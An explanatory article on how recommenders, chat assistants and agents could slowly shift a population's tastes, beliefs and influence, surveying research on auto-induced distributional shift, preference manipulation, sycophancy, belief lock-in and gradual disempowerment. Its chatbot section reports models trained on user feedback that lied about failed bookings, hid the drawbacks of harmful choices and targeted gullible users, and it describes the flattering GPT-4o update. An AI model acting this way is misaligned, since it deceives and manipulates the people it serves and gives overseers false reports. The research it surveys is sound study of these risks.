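# Monitoring and governing AI systems that slowly shape whole populations

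## The systems in question and what they could change

A handful of AI systems now reach a billion people or more and adapt to them continually, while human staff review very few of the outputs individually. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance ask how such systems could change what a whole population believes, what it wants and how it lives over years or generations. They worry about *gradual steering*, a sustained push in one direction, intended or not, in steps too small to stand out individually. They also study how to measure that influence and which audits, laws and institutions might limit it.

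Nobody has shown that any existing AI system has steered a society over generations. ChatGPT, the best-known assistant, was released in November 2022. Experiments have measured effects over periods from minutes to a few months, so claims about decades rest on argument. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) reserved "long-term" for effects that many future generations would feel, and gave a hundred years as an example. They listed people's values and the ways a society forms its beliefs among the things AI could change for that long, and left open whether the result would be good or bad.

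Institutions have long influenced people across generations. Schools settle what most children read. Laws against smoking indoors changed a habit first and then, some years later, people's sense of what is normal. Television gave whole countries the same things to argue about. An objection to AI systems therefore has to concern how they influence people, not just that they do so or for how long. Anyone can read a curriculum, a parliament can repeal a law, and two readers of one newspaper see the same front page. When a system adapts to each person, there is no shared version for people to examine. Older institutions have also been misused, and governments have run propaganda through schools and broadcasters for as long as they have had them. Where acceptable influence ends and manipulation begins is a separate question.

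### Three kinds of system

Recommender systems choose what a person sees next, such as a video, a post or a product. In a common design, a model estimates how likely the person is to click on each candidate item, finish it or return to the app afterwards, and the software ranks the items by those estimates. The person's response then goes into the data for the next round of training. Tuning a recommender for retention, the share of users who return after a set time such as a month, rewards it for something that happens well after it shows an item. A recommender tuned this way is a mild case of a *long-horizon system*, an AI system whose objective or training rewards effects that arrive long after the action. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube all rely on recommenders, and each has passed a billion monthly app users, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*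 (2026).

General assistants answer whatever people ask, from homework to divorce. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). That is about one person in seven worldwide, if each user is a different person. The count was 900 million in late February, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). PYMNTS reported that Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, a figure that isn't comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count.

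An assistant's developer can have a commercial incentive to keep people using it, even if retention is not the assistant's objective. Advertising generally earns more the more people use a product, and OpenAI reported that a pilot of advertising in ChatGPT passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. This incentive is not evidence of how OpenAI trains its models.

Autonomous agents carry out a task as a series of actions, observing the result of each before choosing the next. Such agents already write a good deal of software, but agents with goals that reach years ahead mostly do not exist yet. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, describes *long-term planning agents*, which would plan over long periods far more effectively than humans do. Some researchers want governments to ban them outright. Osogami points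 out that such an agent would not need a robot body, because it could act on the world by shaping what people do. His present-day examples are a legal team that submitted fictitious cases from ChatGPT to a court, and a woman who lost 830,000 euros to a romance fraud that used AI-generated photos. These cases show that people act on what AI systems produce, but neither involved an agent with its own plan, so they provide little evidence about whether AI agents could steer people.

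### Hours against generations

The usual measure of how far AI agents are from being able to pursue anything over a generation comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of human working time. The horizon is the length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. For OpenAI's o3 model, it was around 110 minutes.

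By 2026 the best agents had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

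Sixteen hours is two working days, while a generation is 50,000 working hours (25 years of 2,000 hours each), roughly 3,000 times as long. The horizon has been growing exponentially, so it would reach that length after eleven to twelve doublings. That would take about four years at one doubling every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives, and nearly seven years at one every seven months, the average since 2019 in METR's original paper.

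This arithmetic deserves little trust as a forecast, though measurement error is not the main reason. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only a little more than one doubling.

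The bigger problem is that the number measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, which METR says explicitly is not how long an agent can act on its own. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task. METR's established tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that software can check, whereas a plan to change what a country believes by 2050 can't be scored until 2050. Newsroom America notes that training by trial and reward is hard to apply where success is slow to confirm. AI systems' weakness at such work shows in METR's new open-ended tasks, where METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

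Figures from ordinary work partly support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, treats data of this kind as proof that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overestimate what agents can do in practice. He is probably right about agents' level of performance, but the two success rates were only 23% and 13% in March, so messy work is not a fixed barrier.

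The gap between hours and generations matters for agents that would have to plan a generation ahead. Recommenders and assistants could change a population over 25 years without any planning, just by continuing to push it in the same direction.

### What "little human oversight" means

Companies that run these systems test them before release, filter some outputs and look into complaints, but they don't review each action, let alone its distant effects. People choose the objective and then see summary figures on how many users came back, how long they stayed and how many complained.

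Even if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent only one message a week, and a reviewer spent one minute on each answer, the reviewing would take roughly 20 million hours a week, or full-time work for half a million people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI labour in general to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for humans to oversee closely.

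Even half a million reviewers would miss most of what matters here if they checked outputs one at a time. Osogami assumes that each single action of an agent is harmless, because developers can spot and exclude the harmful ones. But nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions, each one optimised, is harmless too. His subject is catastrophic risk from agents, but the reasoning also applies to a feed or an assistant. A reviewer could approve every answer without seeing the pattern they form together. Summary figures cover all the answers but leave out important information. A retention rate, for example, is the same whether people return because the product helps them or because they have dropped everything else they used to do in the evening.

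### Direct and indirect influence

A woman might ask an assistant each evening what to cook. If it suggests a quick dish from a supermarket meal kit and she makes it, the assistant has influenced her directly. One message affected one decision, and anyone who reads the exchange can see how the two connect.

Over the next year she stops going to the greengrocer on the corner. Many of her neighbours, who have been getting similar suggestions, stop going too, and the shop closes.

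Ten years later her children prefer food that comes in kits and don't know what to do with a raw beetroot. The same is true of the children next door, whose parents have never used an assistant. This is *indirect influence*, an effect on people that comes through their surroundings, other people or later choices, rather than through one message or decision. An examiner who read every conversation in the town would find recipes, but no assistant arguing against greengrocers.

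### Where slow change comes from

The beetroot could have disappeared for different reasons. An operator may have intended such a change. For example, the supermarket chain might pay to have its kits come up first, or a government might have the national assistant favour one version of the country's history.

It may also be a side effect of optimisation, without anyone at the company having an opinion about greengrocers. People who cook from kits come back the next evening slightly more often, and training for retention strengthens whatever tends to come before a return.

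AI systems can also take over roles that people used to play. If an AI assistant orders the food and another system chooses the supermarket's stock, people no longer make the small daily choices from which shops once learned what they like. Kulveit and colleagues base their whole argument on this kind of replacement. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If people are no longer needed, both sources of influence weaken, a process they call gradual disempowerment. It doesn't require anyone to plot it, and they hold that making each AI system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

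That is an argument about the future. According to the paper's figures, labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so the replacement was not yet visible in national totals when the paper was written.

Each origin calls for different evidence. An intended change tends to leave contracts, instructions and people who remember giving them. With a side effect, investigators may find only an objective and a log of results, and the engineers can truthfully deny any plan. Replacement may have no single culprit, because it happens across many firms that each had a sensible reason to automate. Real cases could easily mix all of these origins.

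### Effects, comparison groups and standard deviations

Saying that a system changed people is a causal claim. The *causal effect* of a system on a person is the difference between how that person turns out with it and how they would have turned out without it. Only one of these outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the difference for an individual.

To measure a system's effect, researchers randomly assign a large number of people either to use it or to go without it (the *comparison group*), then compare the two groups' averages later. Because assignment is random, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference too large for chance to explain was caused by the system. Comparisons without random assignment easily mislead. For example, if heavy users of a political video feed hold strong opinions, the feed may have caused those opinions,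 or people who already held them may have been more likely to watch.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often express the gap in *standard deviations* (SD), the usual spread of the measured attitude among people:

effect in SD = (average with the system − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100 with an SD of 20 points, and the users of some system average 52 while the comparison group averages 50. The effect is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1 SD. No user would notice a two-point change in their own rating. But if the ratings follow a bell curve and half of the comparison group supports the policy, about 54% of the users do. Among 1.2 billion users, those four percentage points amount to 48 million more supporters.

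How much such effects matter over a generation depends largely on whether they add up. A push of 0.01 SD a month that never faded would total 1.2 SD after ten years, enough to shift an even split of opinion to roughly 88 to 12. If each month's push wore off before the next one came, the total would stay near zero. Researchers can hardly distinguish these two cases with a study of a few weeks.

Even a much longer study could miss changes that affect the whole town. If researchers randomly gave the assistant to half the town for ten years, the greengrocer would close for everybody. Both halves would end up eating much the same food, so researchers would measure almost no difference between them even though the town had changed a great deal. They could assign whole towns instead of individuals, but they would then need many towns, ten years and a way to stop people in the comparison towns from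 using the assistant.

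## How a system comes to change the people it serves

Small pushes are more likely to add up when a system keeps learning from people it has already changed. For example, a video recommender shows someone a clip about a burglary, and she becomes slightly more interested in crime. The next day she watches two crime clips to the end. The company logs both and uses them as evidence of what she likes when it next trains the model. The updated model ranks crime clips higher for her, she sees more of them, and the cycle repeats.

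A recommendation system's log doesn't record where a user's interest came from. Engineers usually train recommendation models as if the audience stayed the same whatever the model does. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced a term for what happens when that assumption fails. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's users or inputs caused by the system's own outputs. In a feed, individual users' interests may change, or some kinds of user may leave while others stay.

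Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing the crashes it warns about. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks is more troubling, because its score rises if the model gets better at predicting people, but also if people become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues consider raising the score by changing people a form of cheating.

### News and outrage

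Suppose a feed can show a reader either news or outrage. He clicks on news 30% of the time. He clicks on outrage 25% of the time at first, but each showing adds one percentage point until the rate reaches 60%, where it stays. For up to 36 showings, the expected number of clicks on outrage is

clicks after n showings = 0.25n + 0.01 × n(n − 1)/2

and every later showing adds 0.6.

| Showings | Expected clicks, news only | Expected clicks, outrage only |
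|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 11 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 36 | 10.8 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 30 | 53.7 |

The two choices tie over 11 showings, and outrage gets more clicks over any longer horizon. A recommender optimised for total clicks over 100 showings will therefore show outrage from the start, even though this loses a few clicks early on. By the end, the reader clicks on outrage twice as often as he ever clicked on news. Nobody asked for this change in taste. The company wanted clicks, and the reader mildly preferred news. Because he now clicks more, he looks better served in the company's figures.

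The incentive depends on how far his taste can move. If his click rate for outrage levelled off at 30%, the system would never gain clicks overall by showing it. Real readers also get bored, and a taste may fade once the system stops showing that content.

The company could try to avoid the problem by having the system maximise only the next click. The system would then show the reader news, which he clicks 30% of the time, instead of outrage, which he clicks 25% of the time, and his taste would not change. But feeds commonly show some items at random to learn how people respond. After six random showings of outrage, this reader's click rate for it rises to 31%. A system that retrains on his recent clicks will then switch to outrage and stay there, even though it maximises only the next click.

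Metric tuning can have the same effect. Companies try out versions of a feed on different users and keep the one that scores better. Suppose one version favours outrage. It loses a test of seven showings per reader, with 1.96 expected clicks against 2.1, but easily wins a test of 100 showings. Because the company compares total clicks over the whole test, the longer test favours the version that changes the reader, even though neither version plans anything.

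### Pressure without a plan

Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection in environments simple enough that the incentive was obvious. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The researchers set the agent to count only the current reward, so it should defect. In another test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. If it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, its current score drops, but the other number becomes easier to predict in the next round.

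Ordinary training almost always produced the intended short-sighted behaviour. The researchers then added population-based training, which tunes many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to every learner's settings. Each learner was still short-sighted, but in large populations many agents came to cooperate and many predictors came to guess high. A learner whose behaviour happened to improve its later results had a better score when the copying took place, so that behaviour spread.

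Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sometimes failed even with no outer process tuning it, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeats its last move, so cooperation tends to coincide with the high reward earned by the previous cooperation, and the algorithm credits that reward to the present move. Setting a system to optimize only immediate reward therefore does not guarantee that it will behave that way.

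The researchers also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any investment it makes. In both tests the unwanted behaviour fell to nearly its normal level, though small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

A later experiment in the same paper simulated a news site. At each step a user arrives, the recommender picks the top article, and the user clicks on something. Users whose interests match the top article come back more often, and seeing a topic always increases a user's interest in it. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, changed the readership faster and moved users' interests further. After a few hundred steps, the readership typically consisted of one type of user. Context swapping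 did not work well here.

The researchers built the shift into the simulation, but they found that a different tuning method, population-based training, could increase it while the stated goal remained accuracy. Among learners of equal accuracy, this method caused more shift only when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This hints that better systems are more prone to the problem, though one toy simulation cannot establish it.

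### Tastes that are easier to satisfy

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines how optimizing a feed over a long horizon changes people's tastes. Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, and everyone starts near 130 degrees. Users choose from what the feed offers and gradually adopt preferences they expect it to satisfy, a pattern the researchers adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users with preferences around 270 degrees choose more predictably, so the feed can get more engagement from people who have moved there.

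Researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at each step and another to maximise it over the whole interaction, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They scored the items each recommender chose against users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
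|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender produced 31% more engagement than the one-step version by concentrating users' tastes in one region, far from where they began. Users liked what they chose, but it had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The one-step recommender moved users' tastes in the same direction, but less far.

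The team weighted all three scores equally when training the penalised version. Users then stayed much closer to their starting tastes. Engagement fell to about 30% below that of the unpenalised long-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree. The random feed serves here as a *reference path*, an estimate of how people would have changed without the system. Choosing a fair reference path is partly a moral question.

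Carroll and colleagues also wanted to predict such shifts before anyone releases a recommender. They trained a model on past records of what users saw and chose, and used it to simulate how tastes would change under a new system. The model correctly ranked the penalised long-horizon system above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised system's combined score as 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33.

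The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which changing the preferences of simulated people would be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can find such a strategy when one exists, but not how often real people's preferences are that easy to change.

### Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

A chatbot can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings much as a feed learns from clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small safety-trained language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, where a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

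Another setting comes closer to changing a person. Simulated users ask whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it enjoy it in the short run and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. As with the outrage feed, the score rose because users acted differently. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic for most people.

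The researchers therefore tested what happens if only a few users reward bad advice. In therapy-like conversations, they made 2% of users gullible. The model learned to encourage harmful urges in that 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering worked better in some settings. But when the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the booking data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

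Training over up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two, so these experiments don't confirm that a longer horizon makes matters worse. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and predict that better methods will change the result.

Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart, a reaction users give to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlate with retention. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The team then used predicted hearts as a reward in training, alongside helpfulness and safety.

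In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone became more bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Pushed too far, the training produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart when they end a chat. Han and colleagues thus demonstrated, in a working product, the half of the loop in which users' reactions change the model. They did not measure whether the users changed.

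OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. A trial with a small number of users looked good, and although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Its early assessment was that several changes, including the new reward, had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

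In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This may well discourage flattery that people come to regret. But it also means judging the assistant over a longer period, which is what makes changing the reader worthwhile in the news and outrage example. The result will depend on whether OpenAI can distinguish people the assistant has helped from people whose expectations it has lowered.

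A chatbot's flattery is weak evidence that user feedback caused it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared successive training stages of several open models and traced most of their sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, to pre-training on large amounts of text and fine-tuning on example answers. Later training on people's preferences had a secondary role. Earlier findings, which *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews, are mixed. In a preference dataset from Anthropic, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. One team found sycophancy in models that had only been through pre-training, but the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. Training on preferences probably amplifies a tendency the models already have.

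### Opinions that come back as evidence

Beliefs can circulate in the same way as tastes. People pick up ideas from a language model and repeat them in their own writing, and developers train the next model on that writing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could leave a population confident of something false and hard to persuade otherwise. The trouble comes from double counting, because users treat the model as an independent source even though its answers already contain their own opinions.

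Their mathematical model has N members, one AI system and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each receives fresh but noisy evidence at every step. The AI system gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI system's answer a weight of λ₂. The people don't talk to one another. An opinion that travels from people to the AI system and back has its weight multiplied on each round trip by

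(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is 1 or less, new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. If it is greater than 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence arrives, and the group settles on a wrong value with growing confidence. With 100 people, this happens whenever both weights exceed 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues warn against assuming that almost any weights would be sufficient with a billion users, because people give each person in a huge crowd less weight than they give a friend. Their formula also leaves out fact-checking and whatever models learn independently of human opinion. The theorem doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up, so a trivial but permanent error would satisfy it.

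The team also simulated the process in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small language model play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debate forum. Another copy played an expert but secretly formed its views by summarising theirs. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. In one run, two opposed camps had merged after 200 rounds. But the team told the copies to consult the expert and update their opinions, and gave them no new facts, so the simulation left out much of what changes people's minds.

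Qiu and colleagues studied real use in WildChat, a year's record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages and looked for abrupt changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Variety turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. Over the longer term, it fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed a loss of variety after updates, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

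Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may simply attract different tasks, and what people type to a chatbot is a poor record of what they believe. The data are consistent with a feedback loop but are far from showing that anyone's beliefs have become locked in.

### When people are no longer needed

A feed depends on people for clicks, and a chatbot trained on ratings depends on people to provide them. The second route, gradual disempowerment, begins instead when institutions stop depending on people, who then lose influence over those institutions. Kulveit and colleagues add that where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. Problems in one institution then spread to others. If all institutions change in this way, people may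 lose the ability to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps even to secure what they need to survive.

In the economy, the pressure comes from competition. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets faster software decide. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes automating those jobs more attractive. Total output could grow throughout, so this need not look like decline. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, so good pay in the early years would be little reassurance.

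Because ideas have needed people to carry them, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of a culture's material, harmful ideas could outlast the communities they damage. Kulveit and colleagues give the small, early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the same persona. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because language models reproduce it so easily.

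Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded state to *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would be in a similar position. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built while a government depends on its citizens may survive after that dependence ends.

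Each partial remedy for a failing institution relies more on another institution that is under the same pressure. Suppose AI systems do most of the work, and a healthy state tries to repair the economy by sharing out the profits. Household incomes recover, but citizens now depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. If officials also protect the public from harmful AI content, they gain power over what voters hear. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

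### Objections to the disempowerment argument

Earlier machines destroyed many jobs, yet people on the whole ended up better off, which seems to count against this argument. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work. The disagreement therefore depends on whether some large category of valuable work will stay human. If it does, much of their argument fails, because employers and governments will still need people.

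Kulveit and colleagues think people may fail to notice or stop the change, because prosperity could hide their loss of influence and those who hold back will lose out to those who don't. The history of tobacco gives some support both to this view and to the more hopeful one. Governments eventually restricted smoking against the wishes of a rich industry, but only after decades of harm, and while politicians still needed voters and the state still needed healthy workers. Such a late correction may be impossible if the public has lost its leverage by then.

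A sceptic can also doubt the premise that institutions serve people reasonably well today. Many already serve a wealthy or well-organised minority, so it is unclear how much alignment there is to lose. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the present arrangement satisfies human wishes to some degree. A lower starting point wouldn't protect people from disempowerment, but it would make it harder to tell how much of a later decline AI had caused. Proposed measures of human influence would have to account for this difficulty.

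The hardest objection to answer seems to be that AI systems that faithfully serve their users could warn them about a loss of influence, negotiate for them and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues answer that every system could follow its instructions while competition pushed society as a whole somewhere nobody wanted to go. Traffic jams show that this can happen, since they form even though every driver is in full control of a car. But drivers also agree to traffic lights, and good advisers might make similar agreements easier to reach. The paper gives reasons to expect coordination to get harder, including governments' growing power over culture and behaviour, but it has no measurements to show which effect is larger.

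## Which kinds of influence count as wrongful

Teachers, doctors and friends also change people, so anyone who monitors an AI system needs a standard for deciding which changes to object to. Suppose an assistant advises millions of people about money, and over ten years its users go from keeping 60% of their savings in shares, on average, to keeping 35%. Training for retention has favoured cautious answers, because people who lose money in a bad year tend to abandon the assistant, while people with plain savings accounts stay. Nobody at the company set out to make customers cautious. Similar people who never used the assistant also became more careful as they got older, but they keep 50% in shares.

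Some users will be glad they were cautious when the next crash comes, while others will retire with less money than they could have had. Whether the assistant wronged them depends on which standard of wrongful influence is applied.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues examined how a system might manipulate people without its designers intending it. They found that existing definitions of manipulation draw on four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

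A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects, then checking whether a path runs from the system's action, through a change in the person, to the reward. The savings assistant has such a path, because cautious advice makes users cautious and cautious users stay. This element doesn't require anyone to have a plan. If the assistant had instead learned its caution from newspaper columns in its training data, its users could have changed just as much without this incentive. A system may also have an incentive to change people but never act on it.

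Intent is the element most clearly missing when no one wants the result. Carroll and colleagues would attribute intent to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. One definition they review, inspired by criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. The savings assistant had alternatives, and giving cautious advice improved its score. But it never observed anyone's savings ten years later, and it didn't need to foresee them to give the advice.

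Another proposed test is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Suppose cautious users were the ones who left. The assistant already in use would keep giving the same advice, but a retrained version would probably recommend more shares. The company's cycle of training and release would therefore pass the test even though the assistant alone fails it, which is a reason to examine the whole cycle.

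Dropping intent from the definition creates a different problem, because a system that did something covert and harmful once, while trying random actions, could then count as manipulative.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. The savings assistant isn't trying to change anyone's character, so strictly speaking it has no attempt to hide. Its users read every piece of advice but are unaware of the overall shift, and the company may be too. Almost all slow change is therefore covert if covertness only requires that people be unaware of the effect, but almost no unintended change is covert if it requires concealment.

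Influence can still be harmful when nobody intends it. Under one definition in the paper, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Whether the advice harmed the savers in this sense depends on the stock market, so the same advice could be harmful in one decade and helpful in the next. Applying the definition also requires estimating how they would have lived without the assistant and deciding how much security is worth compared with wealth.

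Some researchers avoid these judgments by treating all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn more. It would also exclude the savings assistant, whose influence is not intentional. Lawmakers who define manipulation have to make similar choices.

### Which version of a person counts

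A user's view of what harms her may change along with her savings. For example, she might want investments that grow quickly at 35 and safer ones at 45, and at each age she would call the other plan a mistake. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this problem into mathematical form.

AI researchers commonly model a task with a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a reward function that scores what happens. The 2024 model adds the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers whatever affects her judgments, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* can now change both the situation *s* and the person:

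(s, θ, a) → (next s, next θ)

Each version of a person, θ, has its own reward function, so different versions can score the same event differently. If no single way of behaving is best for every version the person could become, the model alone doesn't determine what the system should do.

In the main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he is shown at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each later one at +100. After three showings the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the total will convert him. The same numbers would fit a compulsive gambler whom an assistant turns into a saver, a change many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to distinguish good influence from bad.

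They compared eight objectives a designer might give a system. The last column of the table below applies each one to a saver who starts out comfortable with risk.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Problem in the savings case |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Making her cautious pays off if cautious people are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Any pressure is acceptable if she ends up approving |
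| Initial reward | Hers at the start | The assistant keeps recommending shares after she has good reasons to want safety |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person she would have become without the system | Anything wiser that she learns from the assistant doesn't count |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | The assistant can't explain anything that might change what she wants |
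| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | Soothing her today can still pay off, and the assistant can't plan for her retirement |
| Privileged reward | That of one version chosen as correct | Somebody has to decide how cautious she should be |
| ParetoUD | That of every version she could become | The assistant may be limited to advice such as pointing out hidden fees |

Real-time reward resembles the objective of recommenders that maximise total engagement. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the earlier news and outrage example for a simple setting in which a person can change once and never change back. If the system can satisfy the changed person better on average over the long run, changing her becomes the best strategy once the horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create others, such as an incentive to use clickbait, which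 raises engagement immediately and loses trust only later.

Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. It gives no weight to what they thought beforehand, so an answer can score well by flattering them.

Initial reward judges an assistant by the person's starting preferences, so the assistant can't change the standard by changing what she wants. But this standard can trap her in views she would otherwise have outgrown. It can also lead the assistant to push her away from her starting preferences, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though by then he scores every further step at −10.

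The most cautious objective, *ParetoUD*, allows a system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as with no system. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. Doing nothing always passes, and where the versions disagree strongly, it may be the only policy that does. The constrained objective has a similar weakness, and in most of the paper's examples its only solution is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that there may be reason to reconsider building a system that can't help without favouring one version over another.

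These small examples are built to expose flaws, so they don't show how often the flaws would matter in practice. Carroll and colleagues also note that people can usually help friends whose wishes change, without any theory of which wishes have authority. But a friend advises a few people and can see how they are doing, whereas a company has to write down an objective for millions.

### Asking people how they want to change

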